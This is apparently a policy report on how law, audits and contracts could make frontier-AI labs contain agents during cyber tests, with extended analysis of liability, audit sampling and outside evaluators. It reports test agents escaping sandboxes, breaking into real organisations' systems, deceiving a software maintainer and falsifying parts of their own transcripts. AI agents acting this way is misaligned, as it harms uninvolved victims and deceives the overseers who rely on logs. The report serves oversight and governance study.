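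Any such order would have to be precise. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that told LabMD, a medical testing company, to maintain reasonable data security, because the order didn't make clear what would violate it. That ruling doesn't bind California's courts, but an order telling OpenAI to use "adequate safeguards" would have the same problem. The American agencies' practices would help, since a judge can tell whether a company has a network allowlist or has tested its monitors.

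The FTC is investigating the whole industry, which answers OpenAI's objection about being singled out. Myrow says the investigation followed the Hugging Face attack, although Axios reported in September that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack. She warns that such investigations can take years. The FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and fine the company for breaking it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over misleading privacy claims and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. A similar order could make containment a firm duty with a serious penalty, but only for the laboratory that received it.

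### Intrusions that no person intended

Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in most countries, but California still needed consumer law because computer-misuse law mostly punishes deliberate acts. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that the person knew the access was unauthorised.

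An AI agent is not a legal person. A company can be guilty of a crime because its employees' knowledge and intentions count as its own, but courts have no settled way of treating an agent's aims like an employee's. A prosecutor would therefore have to show that someone at the laboratory had criminal intent. The staff who set up these tests meant the agent to attack a practice network, and in most known cases they learned about the real target only afterwards, so a conviction seems unlikely.

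This defence weakens as incidents accumulate. The complaint's phrase "ignored or missed" covers two different situations. Staff who missed the signs that agents had got out were at most careless, but staff who recognised the signs and let the run continue came much closer to knowing that the agents were inside other people's systems. American criminal law can also treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it. A laboratory that stopped searching its old runs to avoid bad news would risk being treated this way.

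Victims can bring their own claims under the American statute, but they have to prove the same intention. Under Australia's proposed offence of failing to prevent an AI model from causing harm, a prosecutor would have to prove what the company failed to do rather than what it intended.

### How voluntary guidance can become binding

Negligence law doesn't require intention either. A victim has to show that the tester owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the damage. To decide what reasonable care is, the court will look for a respectable source to compare the tester's conduct with.

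National Law Review expects the October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA to become that benchmark, even though the agencies state that the practices are not legal guidance. In court, an expert witness could go through them and ask why a company had no allowlist and never tested its monitors. The company might have a good answer, since guidance is only evidence of what care requires. But it would have to explain itself, which it doesn't have to do under the guidance alone.

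Following industry practice does not always protect a company from liability. In 1928, two American tugs lost their coal barges in a gale. The tugs had no working radios, so they had missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932) an appeals court held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A tester that left an agent connected to the internet because other testers did the same would face this argument.

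The practices came out in October 2026, so a court could hardly blame a laboratory for not following them in July. The court could still consider the laboratory's own policies and earlier warnings, which California's complaint uses. A laboratory that made the same mistake in 2027 would be in a much worse position.

Negligence law has a serious gap in cases like these, because many courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses and some victims lose very little. The maintainer who rejected the AISI agent's malicious code was deceived and lost some time, and few lawyers would take that to court. Negligence law may therefore do nothing about a near-miss, even an alarming one.

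Guidance can also become binding through insurance. If a laboratory wrongly tells an insurer that it keeps its cyber tests behind an allowlist, it may have no cover when an agent gets out. In 2022 Travelers, an American insurer, went to court to cancel a cyber policy because the customer had allegedly misstated its use of multi-factor authentication (an extra check at login), and the customer agreed to the cancellation. This gives insurers a reason to check what laboratories tell them, though a frontier developer may decide it is rich enough to do without the policy.

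Governments can do the same when they are customers. NIST's rules for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' computers are guidance until a contract includes them, as American defence contracts routinely do. In 2025 Raytheon and a related company paid $8.4 million to settle claims that Raytheon had failed to meet such requirements on an internal development system. The case didn't involve AI, but it shows that a government can use a purchasing contract to set requirements for systems the contractor never sells. A department buying AI models could require the developer to follow the October practices in all its testing, and a developer that gave false assurances would then risk a costly legal claim.

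Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a British certification scheme for firms that evaluate models. AISI would help set the requirements for sensitive work, and the UK Accreditation Service could certify the firms that met them. Their proposal is about the quality of evaluations, but the requirements could include safe containment. Certification could then cover evaluators and contractors, whom the frontier-AI statutes mostly don't cover.

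SB 53 can also make a practice binding. It requires a developer to describe in its framework how it incorporates national standards and industry best practices, and to comply with that framework. If a developer writes in its framework that it follows the NIST practices in its tests, SB 53 requires it to follow them.

The table applies the three tests to each source of obligation and adds whether it reaches a test before release.

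| Source | Duty | Who can act | Penalty | Reaches a test before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access agreements with AISI and CAISSI | None to share a model | Nobody can compel access | Lost cooperation | Only tests the institute carries out |
| White House Accord | A political promise | Nobody under the Accord | None | In principle, but without force |
| Public statements about safety | Not to mislead | FTC, state attorneys general, investors | From a court order to very large sums | Yes, if the statement is about testing |
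| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Mostly not, unless the model later goes on sale |
| California's SB 53 | Follow the published framework | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes, as far as the framework does |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Much the same |
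| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Adequately mitigate catastrophic risk | Federal government, with licensed verifiers | Loss of a verifier's licence; penalties for developers depend on the final text | Probably, since it covers development |
| Public nuisance | Not to endanger the public unreasonably | State attorney general | Court-ordered changes | California says so; no court has ruled |
| Computer-misuse law | Not to break in knowingly | Prosecutors and, in America, victims | Prison, fines or compensation | Yes, but seldom where nobody intended the intrusion |
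| Negligence, with guidance as the benchmark | Take reasonable care | Whoever suffered the damage | Compensation for proven loss | Yes |
| Insurance and procurement | Whatever the contract says | Insurer or customer | Lost cover, lost business or repayment | Yes, if the contract covers testing |

### A test that involves three countries

Suppose a British contractor is testing an unreleased model for a developer in California, and someone at the contractor accidentally leaves an internet connection open. The model fails to find its fictional target, breaks into a German manufacturer's systems and deletes some production records.

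The manufacturer has the most direct claim. It could sue both companies for negligence, the contractor for leaving the connection open and the developer for failing to check. The damage happened in Germany, so a German court would probably hear the case, and under EU rules it would normally apply German law. The deleted records would strengthen the manufacturer's claim, because German law compensates property damage more readily than purely financial loss. A German judge need not follow the American practices or ASD's guidance, but both would be useful evidence of what a careful tester does.

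Collecting the money could be harder than winning the case. If neither company has assets in Germany, the manufacturer may do better to sue the contractor in England, where the court would usually still apply German law, or the developer in California. The manufacturer also needs to prove who made the mistake, and the evidence is in the two companies' logs. If the agent had looked around and left, the only loss might be the cost of an investigation, which could easily be less than the cost of suing.

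The developer could bring a claim against the contractor under their contract. If the contract required an offline environment, this is the simplest claim, and the developer may be able to recover whatever it has to pay the manufacturer. But the developer may prefer to settle quietly, and the manufacturer can't make it enforce a contract between two other companies.

California's attorney general could act against the developer even though the victim is German. The complaint against OpenAI already relies partly on intrusions into Australian government systems. He could use SB 53 if the developer had broken its published framework, or the Unfair Competition Law if it had misdescribed its tests. The FTC could also investigate, because the developer made its decisions in the United States. Neither the attorney general nor the FTC could easily reach the British contractor, which is not a frontier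 developer and may have made no public claims in the United States.

The European Commission would have little to do, although the damage occurred inside the EU. The model was not on the European market, so the AI Act's exclusion for testing would probably apply. If the developer later sold the model in Europe, the Commission could ask what it had learned from the accident. British and German prosecutors would look for a person who knew about the intrusion, and would probably find only an employee who had misconfigured a network. AISI and CAISI could offer technical help, but they could not order either company to do anything.

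German data-protection law would treat the manufacturer as having suffered a data breach. If the agent had accessed personal data and this put people at risk, the manufacturer would have to notify the authorities within 72 hours of finding out or risk a fine.

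## How an outsider could check

Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a laboratory follows a shared practice because the testers hold most of the evidence. To verify whether the laboratory followed the practice in a particular test, an outsider needs evidence that the laboratory couldn't easily have invented.

Transparency is a weaker check because a published policy shows what a company says it does, not what happened in a given run. Anthropic believed its failed tests were offline, and someone who had read every policy and prompt would have made the same mistake. Only checking the machines' actual connections could have corrected it.

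Lu notes that a successful check confirms only the conditions that were checked, and that any relevant change to the configuration calls for a new check. For example, an outsider can verify that a particular machine had no route to the internet at a particular time, but this doesn't show that the laboratory runs its tests safely in general.

Outside assessors have mostly tested models themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add to the evidence for safety claims. To verify containment, assessors would instead have to examine how somebody else tested the model.

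### What there is to check

The most basic thing to check is how the environment was configured during the run. The best evidence is an automatic log of the time, the network settings and the traffic in and out. An auditor can also try to reach the internet from the same machine, but this shows only how the machine is connected that day. Lu recommends an independent verifier that tests each control against fixed criteria, with the criteria and records stored where the agents cannot change them.

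The logs show what the agent did, provided they are complete. To check this, an auditor can compare the list of runs with records the company keeps for other reasons, such as its computing bills. If a run used computing power but left no transcript, the company should be able to explain why.

A signature dated before the run shows that someone approved an internet connection, but the auditor would have to interview that person to learn whether they knew which model would use it. In July, AISI relied on a judgement it had made for weaker models, and a complete set of signatures would not have revealed this.

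Unreported events are the hardest to check because an auditor has no document to ask for. If an auditor had asked OpenAI in early July for a list of its incidents, the company could honestly have left out the Medicare breach, which it hadn't noticed. The evidence has to come from a search of the records, from staff who are willing to talk, or from outsiders who find unexpected access in their own logs.

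Much of this checking doesn't require experts in AI. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that ordinary IT auditors have the skills to check logging and access controls, whereas checking a model requires specialists, who are scarce. But they found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about frontier companies' organisational controls.

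### Why a sample misses rare breaches

Auditors usually save time by reading a sample, which works well when faults are common. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. An auditor who read 30 of the 122 runs at random would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10.

Anthropic's July review found 6 affected runs among 141,006. Suppose an auditor reads *n* of these at random and recognises any breach on sight. The chance that a particular affected run is missing from the sample is 1 − *n*/141,006. The chance that all six are missing is very nearly that figure multiplied by itself six times:

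chance of finding nothing ≈ (1 − *n*/141,006)⁶

The chance that an auditor who reads 1,000 transcripts sees no breach is 0.9929⁶, or about 0.958, so the chance of seeing at least one is roughly 4%. To raise that to 95%, the chance of seeing none has to fall to 0.05. The sixth root of 0.05 is about 0.607, so the auditor can leave about 60.7% of the transcripts unread and has to read the other 39.3%, or about 55,400. At an hour each, that would take one person about 30 years.

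Finding one breach would also identify only one of the three victims. Four of the six runs attacked the same company, and the other two organisations were attacked in one run each. An auditor who read 55,400 transcripts would have about a 13% chance of finding all three.

To find rare breaches, an auditor therefore has to search every record, which in practice requires software. The auditor then has to trust that the records are complete and that the software recognises a breach. Anthropic's first search, for example, missed the set of transcripts that contained its fourth incident. Even with complete records, software that recognises 90% of breaches has only a 0.9⁶, or about 53%, chance of catching all six.

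An auditor can use a random sample to check whether every run has a transcript. If 5% of runs have none, an auditor who picks 100 runs at random from the computing bills and asks for the transcript of each has a better than 99% chance of discovering the gap. To test the software that searches the transcripts for breaches, the auditor can add transcripts of known or simulated breaches to the records and count how many the software finds. Both checks are manageable for an outsider even when the company has hundreds of millions of transcripts.

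### How much access a check needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access that a company can give outsiders. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and the time allowed.

At Access Level 1, evaluators can question the model, including a version without its safety training, and read its written reasoning. The company gives them only brief statements about its own tests. At Level 2, they can also retrain the model, and they get a detailed description of the company's testing methods. At Level 3, they can examine and alter the model's internal workings, and they receive full internal reports and transcripts. Evaluators get at least 20 business days at the first two levels, the period the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations,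 and more at the third. Companies have often given much less time. For example, outside testers had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for people who test models, so they fit an audit of containment only roughly. To read the logs or search for unreported events, an auditor needs the information in Level 3 but may never need access to the model. Level 2 would give the auditor a description of how the company normally sets up its tests, which is useful background but doesn't show how it set up a particular test. No level lists staff interviews, approvals or past network settings, though the last two are internal records at least as sensitive as those in Level 3. Charnock and colleagues accept that companies can mix the levels, so a laboratory could show an auditor its test records without revealing the model's internal workings.

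The access outsiders usually get is of little use for this purpose. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's interface, with access to the model's raw reasoning, a version without safeguards and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. This access, roughly Level 1, let METR study the model but not the machines on which OpenAI ran its own tests. Less than two weeks later, agents in one of those tests got past the barriers meant to isolate them from one another.

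### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest attempt by outsiders to reconstruct a failed test. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted.

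For the two visits originally planned, one day each, OpenAI gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out that its evidence was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and provided nearly 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators learned only on this third visit that a term they had taken for a stage of the agents' project was the name of an agent directing much of it. If METR had published after two days, it would have misunderstood part of what happened.

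To test how complete the new records were, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. From this sample, it estimated that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Establishing that the records were genuine was harder, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts and had got into OpenAI's infrastructure before the company copied the messages. METR found no sign of successful tampering on a larger scale but couldn't rule it out.

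The search tool was also a weakness. The team had six days to review over a thousand very long transcripts, so it left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes, including one that left a large amount of data out of an early chart. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. METR noticed no deliberate deception but wasn't confident that it would have noticed any. A model from another company would have been a useful cross-check, but using one would have required OpenAI to let a competitor's product read its internal records.

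The agreed scope limited the result more than any of these difficulties did. METR and OpenAI settled on seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why. They left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went and whether the planned repairs were adequate. METR's findings about the agents are well supported, but they therefore don't establish whether OpenAI followed good containment practice. METR had separately described a fuller investigation that would cover active safeguards, causes in training and whether the repairs were likely to work. The Decoder reports that it could take weeks or months.

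### Assessors inside the laboratories

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September might show how a laboratory tests on an ordinary day, which a visit after an accident can't do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said they would have "employee-like access".

Anthropic had its first team in place within five weeks. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR alone in the top tier and the biosecurity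 non-profit SecureBio in the lowest.

OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November. The table compares them with Anthropic's two most developed arrangements.

| Assessor | Task | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
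| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run; a second assessment will test the monitors | Versions of the model from that run, with its training, test and monitoring records | OpenAI says reports will follow |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | OpenAI says reports will follow |
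| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs by studying the model's internal workings | Internal models and systems | Its findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Most internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its own assessments, from which Anthropic may remove only narrow categories of information |
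| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | What a narrow review requires | Only what Anthropic approves |

On paper, METR's position at Anthropic is better for verifying a testing practice. Its task includes incidents and practices, and the excluded material has little to do with whether a test machine was online. However, a contractor built the environments where Anthropic's incidents happened, and access to Anthropic's systems may not extend to the contractor's.

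None of OpenAI's four assessors is specifically assigned to check how the company isolates its tests, though METR's assessment of the monitors comes closest. The agreements are still an advance in some respects. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, far longer than the usual few days or weeks. Goodfire will study the internal workings of unreleased models. Charnock and colleagues said in January that no outside evaluator had yet tried this on a closed model.

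The terms nevertheless fall short of Altman's promise. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but says the programme doesn't give them the access an employee has. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It also reports that OpenAI admits in a footnote that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these details come from the companies' own announcements.

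The restrictions on talking to staff matter most for finding unreported events. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Such an employee couldn't discuss a concealed incident with Apollo without OpenAI first knowing about the conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

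Even unrestricted access wouldn't give the assessors enough time. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security consultant Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom regulators permanently station in large banks, but Krell notes that those banks get whole teams with decades of established procedure. He is right if the six are supposed to read everything, but they could do much more by checking whether the company's records and search tools are reliable and choosing for themselves which tests to examine closely.

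### What assessors may say

An assessor may find a problem but be unable to publish it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because outsiders who work for several laboratories could reveal one company's methods to another. But readers can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or the company's reputation.

The terms for outside evaluators improved during 2026. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's June evaluation before publication. METR and Redwood then spent three weeks in July and August examining OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood weren't free to disclose those removals independently. In its August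 report on the Hugging Face attack, METR could at least state whether OpenAI had removed anything important to the report's conclusions.

Under the autumn agreements, METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions without revealing what they cover. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redaction weakens the report. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Readers can therefore learn where evidence is missing, even though they can't see it.

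In the pilot review, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but neither organisation had verified this. If an agreement ends with the report, the public must rely on the company's word about the repairs, so assessors should have a right to return and test them.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

All these assessors depend on the company for future access. METR takes no payment from developers for such work, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 during the Hugging Face investigation. METR says it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but it shows that refusing a fee doesn't make an assessor fully independent.

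Anthropic expects its evaluators to be independent, for instance by owning none of its shares and taking none of its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. But Anthropic still chooses them. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is more awkward, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its work. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for over $5 billion, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

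Assessors can be careless as well as compromised. AISI and Irregular both know more about testing than most auditors, and both had an accident. Reading records is safer than running new tests, so a laboratory should let auditors start with the records. Anyone who runs an agent with reduced safeguards needs the same containment as the laboratory, and someone to check that containment.

#### Accreditation

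Under an accreditation scheme, an outside body would decide who is competent and independent enough to assess a laboratory. The scheme could build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including sufficient technical access. Britain's proposed certification of evaluators would serve a similar purpose.

Outside audits have a mixed record in other industries. A German certification body officially authorized to approve medical devices certified the French breast-implant maker PIP for years. PIP was secretly filling implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before the certifier's announced visits. French government inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010. Accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors, but auditors also need to visit without warning and choose which records to see.

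#### Pooled funding

Laboratories could instead pay into a common fund, and an independent body would choose the assessors and pay them from it. There is unusually good evidence for this from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

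The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the pooled money contributed by itself. The law also required Gujarat's factories to undergo an audit, but a laboratory could leave a voluntary scheme if it disliked its assigned assessor. Still, a fund could immediately pay for the computing that METR had to accept from OpenAI, and could buy some of it from a different developer.

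#### Mutual inspection

Rival laboratories have the expertise to inspect one another and no wish to flatter each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. This showed that competitors can cooperate on testing, but the models had already been publicly released, and neither company inspected the other's test environments or records.

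American nuclear power offers a closer precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up an institute that sends engineers from other companies to inspect each plant. The results are confidential, but the institute tells the company's chief executive how the plant compares with others, and a poor rating can raise the company's insurance costs. The comparison is imperfect because a federal regulator backs the scheme and nuclear operators compete much less directly than AI laboratories do. Laboratories could reduce the problem of competition by limiting inspections to network settings, logs and approvals. A visiting engineer could then learn whether a rival's test machines were offline without learning how its models work.

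## The arguments for and against binding rules

By November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all restricted internet access in their riskiest work, although no law specifically told them to. People disagree about whether a law should. The case for binding rules is an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Failed tests harm people who never agreed to the risk.
2. Competition wears voluntary commitments down.
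3. Testers know the right safeguards well enough to write them into rules.
4. Somebody can check whether a tester complies.
5. Governments should therefore make the safeguards compulsory.

The argument depends on all four premises. If voluntary commitments lasted, for example, compulsion would be unnecessary, and a rule nobody could check would change little.

### Harm to people outside the test

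The tests affected people and companies that had no part in them: Hugging Face, the companies that Claude broke into, and the programmers whom AISI's agents tried to deceive. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, AISI described its own case as "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organisations".

An example with invented numbers shows why even a competent laboratory might let this happen. Suppose that containing a test properly costs the laboratory 10, and that skipping containment creates a 2% chance of an accident that does 2,000 of damage. The expected damage is then 40. The laboratory bears 15% of that, or 6, through lost customers and compensation, and outsiders bear the rest. A laboratory that looks only at its own accounts will skip containment because doing so saves it 4 on average, even though the laboratory and outsiders together end up 30 worse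 off.

Suppose containment costs a laboratory 10 and prevents damage of 40, of which the laboratory would bear 6. The laboratory would then save 4 by skipping containment. It would choose containment if it bore more than 25% of the damage, or if it expected a fine of more than 4 for skipping it. If containment prevented only half the damage, it would still be worth its cost to everyone together, but it would save the laboratory only 3. The laboratory would then have to bear more than 50% of the damage before it chose to pay for containment.

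The best objection to binding rules is that harm to outsiders justifies making laboratories pay for it, which doesn't require a rule about how to run a test. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, want companies to be liable when their agents do damage. Liability leaves each laboratory free to find the cheapest safeguard that works. In the example, liability would work even if most victims never sued, because the laboratory needs to bear only a little over a quarter of the damage. Nobody knows what share laboratories would bear in practice, though, and it is reduced when victims don't notice an intrusion or lose too little to sue. A very large accident could also cost more than the company owns.

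The laboratories are badly placed to reply that anyone who connects a server to the internet already faces attackers and ought to secure it. According to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats*, OpenAI and Anthropic were among more than 100 organisations that signed an open letter calling current cybersecurity measures inadequate. A volunteer who maintains free software can't be expected to have better ones.

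So the first premise is true, but it doesn't establish how large the harm is. AISI found no real-world harm from its incident, and Services Australia rated the impact of the Medicare breach as low. Damage on this scale justifies a rule that is easy to follow more readily than a burdensome one, and the case for burdensome rules depends on accidents that haven't happened yet.

### Whether laboratories could police one another

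One laboratory's accident can also hurt its rivals. Suppose that four rivals each expect to lose 2 when a laboratory skips containment, because customers and politicians come to distrust the whole industry. Together they lose 8, on top of the 40. A little more than 4 would be enough to persuade the laboratory to use containment. The rivals could pay that much towards its containment costs, or threaten it with a penalty of the same size, and still be better off without any help from a state. No rival would do this alone, since it would spend more than 4 to save 2, so they would need an organisation to share the cost.

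Some evidence suggests that the damage spreads in this way. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concludes that the incidents have damaged trust in AI, not just in the companies responsible. The FTC's investigation also covers the whole industry. But a customer who leaves OpenAI after an accident may go to Anthropic, which would then gain from the accident.

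A more serious difficulty is that an accident damages the laboratories' shared reputation only if the public hears about it. Laboratories could protect that reputation more easily by keeping one another's secrets than by policing one another. Policing by rivals would therefore work much better alongside a duty to report incidents to someone outside the industry. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, which draws lessons from safety schemes in aviation and nuclear power, also gives the state a role, with five of its recommendations for industry consortia and two for national regulators.

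### Competition and voluntary promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company's safeguards should keep pace with its models. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

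This is the best evidence that competition weakens promises. Anthropic built much of its reputation on safety, yet it made its most demanding commitment depend on its position relative to competitors. People close to the industry describe the same pressure. *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026) quotes David Robinson, a former leader on OpenAI's safety team, as saying that he doesn't think "anyone in the industry" is being safe enough and that the companies still operate too much like start-ups. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports a warning from Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, that competition is now so fierce that companies may sell products they haven't tested enough.

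The pauses of summer 2026 are the best evidence against the need for binding rules, because they show that OpenAI and Anthropic do not always put competition first. Both companies stopped valuable work for weeks, though no law required it. OpenAI also later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported in September had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, accepts that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases.

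However, the companies paused just after accidents that had led to investigations and hostile press coverage. In the terms of the example, they were temporarily bearing much more than 15% of the damage, and they behaved as it predicts. A year without accidents would be a better test of whether their restraint lasts.

Anthropic gave up a promise to stop developing models, and stopping could make a company lose its place in the market. Keeping a test machine offline is a much smaller sacrifice, so companies might still do it even if competition leads them to abandon promises to pause. The second premise is therefore well supported for pauses in development but still unproven for containment.

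### Whether testers know what to require

By the autumn, the American agencies, Australia's ASD and AISI all wanted to limit what an agent can reach and to monitor what it does. OpenAI went further in its November post, calling it responsible "to conduct frontier model training with no live internet access". It now keeps its models in sandboxes isolated inside virtual machines and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan think that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. That sounds too confident, given that the attack involved a flaw nobody had found.

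The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, is much less optimistic in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. It expects that making computer security strong enough for robust containment will take years, and notes that AI capabilities are improving much faster than security. OpenAI itself concluded in July that it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone.

Both views can be right, because testers know several precautions that would be careless to omit but no combination that will reliably contain the most capable agents. A law can require those precautions even if they may not be enough, just as building codes require fire doors although buildings that have them can still burn.

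Binding rules could also require the wrong thing. A rule drafted before the summer, for example, might have got open internet access wrong. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act early but leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. They favour laws such as California's SB 53, because later rules can draw on the evidence that companies have to disclose.

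A government can also write a rule that is easy to change. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have an American regulator set standards using industry practice, the government's technical analysis and independent research. The standards could never fall below a level already set, and the scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The nine-year limit would remove a scheme that had failed, but nine years is so long in AI that regular updates to the standards matter more. The ban on lowering standards could also make it hard to drop a required safeguard that turned out to be useless, because the regulator would have to show that dropping it didn't lower the standard.

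Alternatively, the law could require only that the effects of a test stay inside the test. That wording would never go out of date, but a tester might learn that it had broken the rule only after an accident. The third premise therefore supports a short list of minimum precautions, such as an offline default, a written scope, live monitoring and a rehearsed shutdown, but not yet a detailed code.

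### Whether anyone could enforce the rule

An inspector can check network settings, logs and approvals fairly easily, but finding a rare breach among thousands of test runs is much harder. Enforcement depends on both kinds of check, because a penalty deters a laboratory only to the extent that it expects to be penalized. In the example, the expected penalty for skipping containment has to exceed 4. A fine of 5 is enough if inspectors catch every laboratory that skips it, but the fine has to exceed 40 if they catch one in ten.

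Regulators also can't count on companies to report accidents just because the law requires it. In May 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Brussels has admitted OpenAI didn't submit the accident report the AI Act required. The Commission couldn't fine such companies until August, so the case is little evidence of how well the Act works when companies can be fined.

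Governments also lack people who can do the checking. The House of Commons committee lists the absence of independent verification as one of ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, and Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its supply of assessors. The fourth premise holds for precautions that leave a record, and a government could begin with those, but the premise is weak for incidents that the laboratory hasn't noticed.

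### The main positions

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for formal international oversight. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the signatories don't think voluntary commitments are enough. They want an international body to set containment standards for the whole industry, keep a registry of significant security incidents, and eventually make it public. While governments work on this, they want anyone developing or testing models that can carry out cyberattacks to adopt strict containment immediately. They also want new frontier models to start out under independent oversight and "air-gapped", with no connection to outside networks.

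The registry would probably be easier to create. It would give testers and victims in every country one place to look. A delay before publication would give the owners of vulnerable systems time to repair them. Setting standards would be harder, because an international body can bind a laboratory only through governments willing to enforce its decisions. The American and Chinese governments didn't sign even the voluntary Paris declaration in November.

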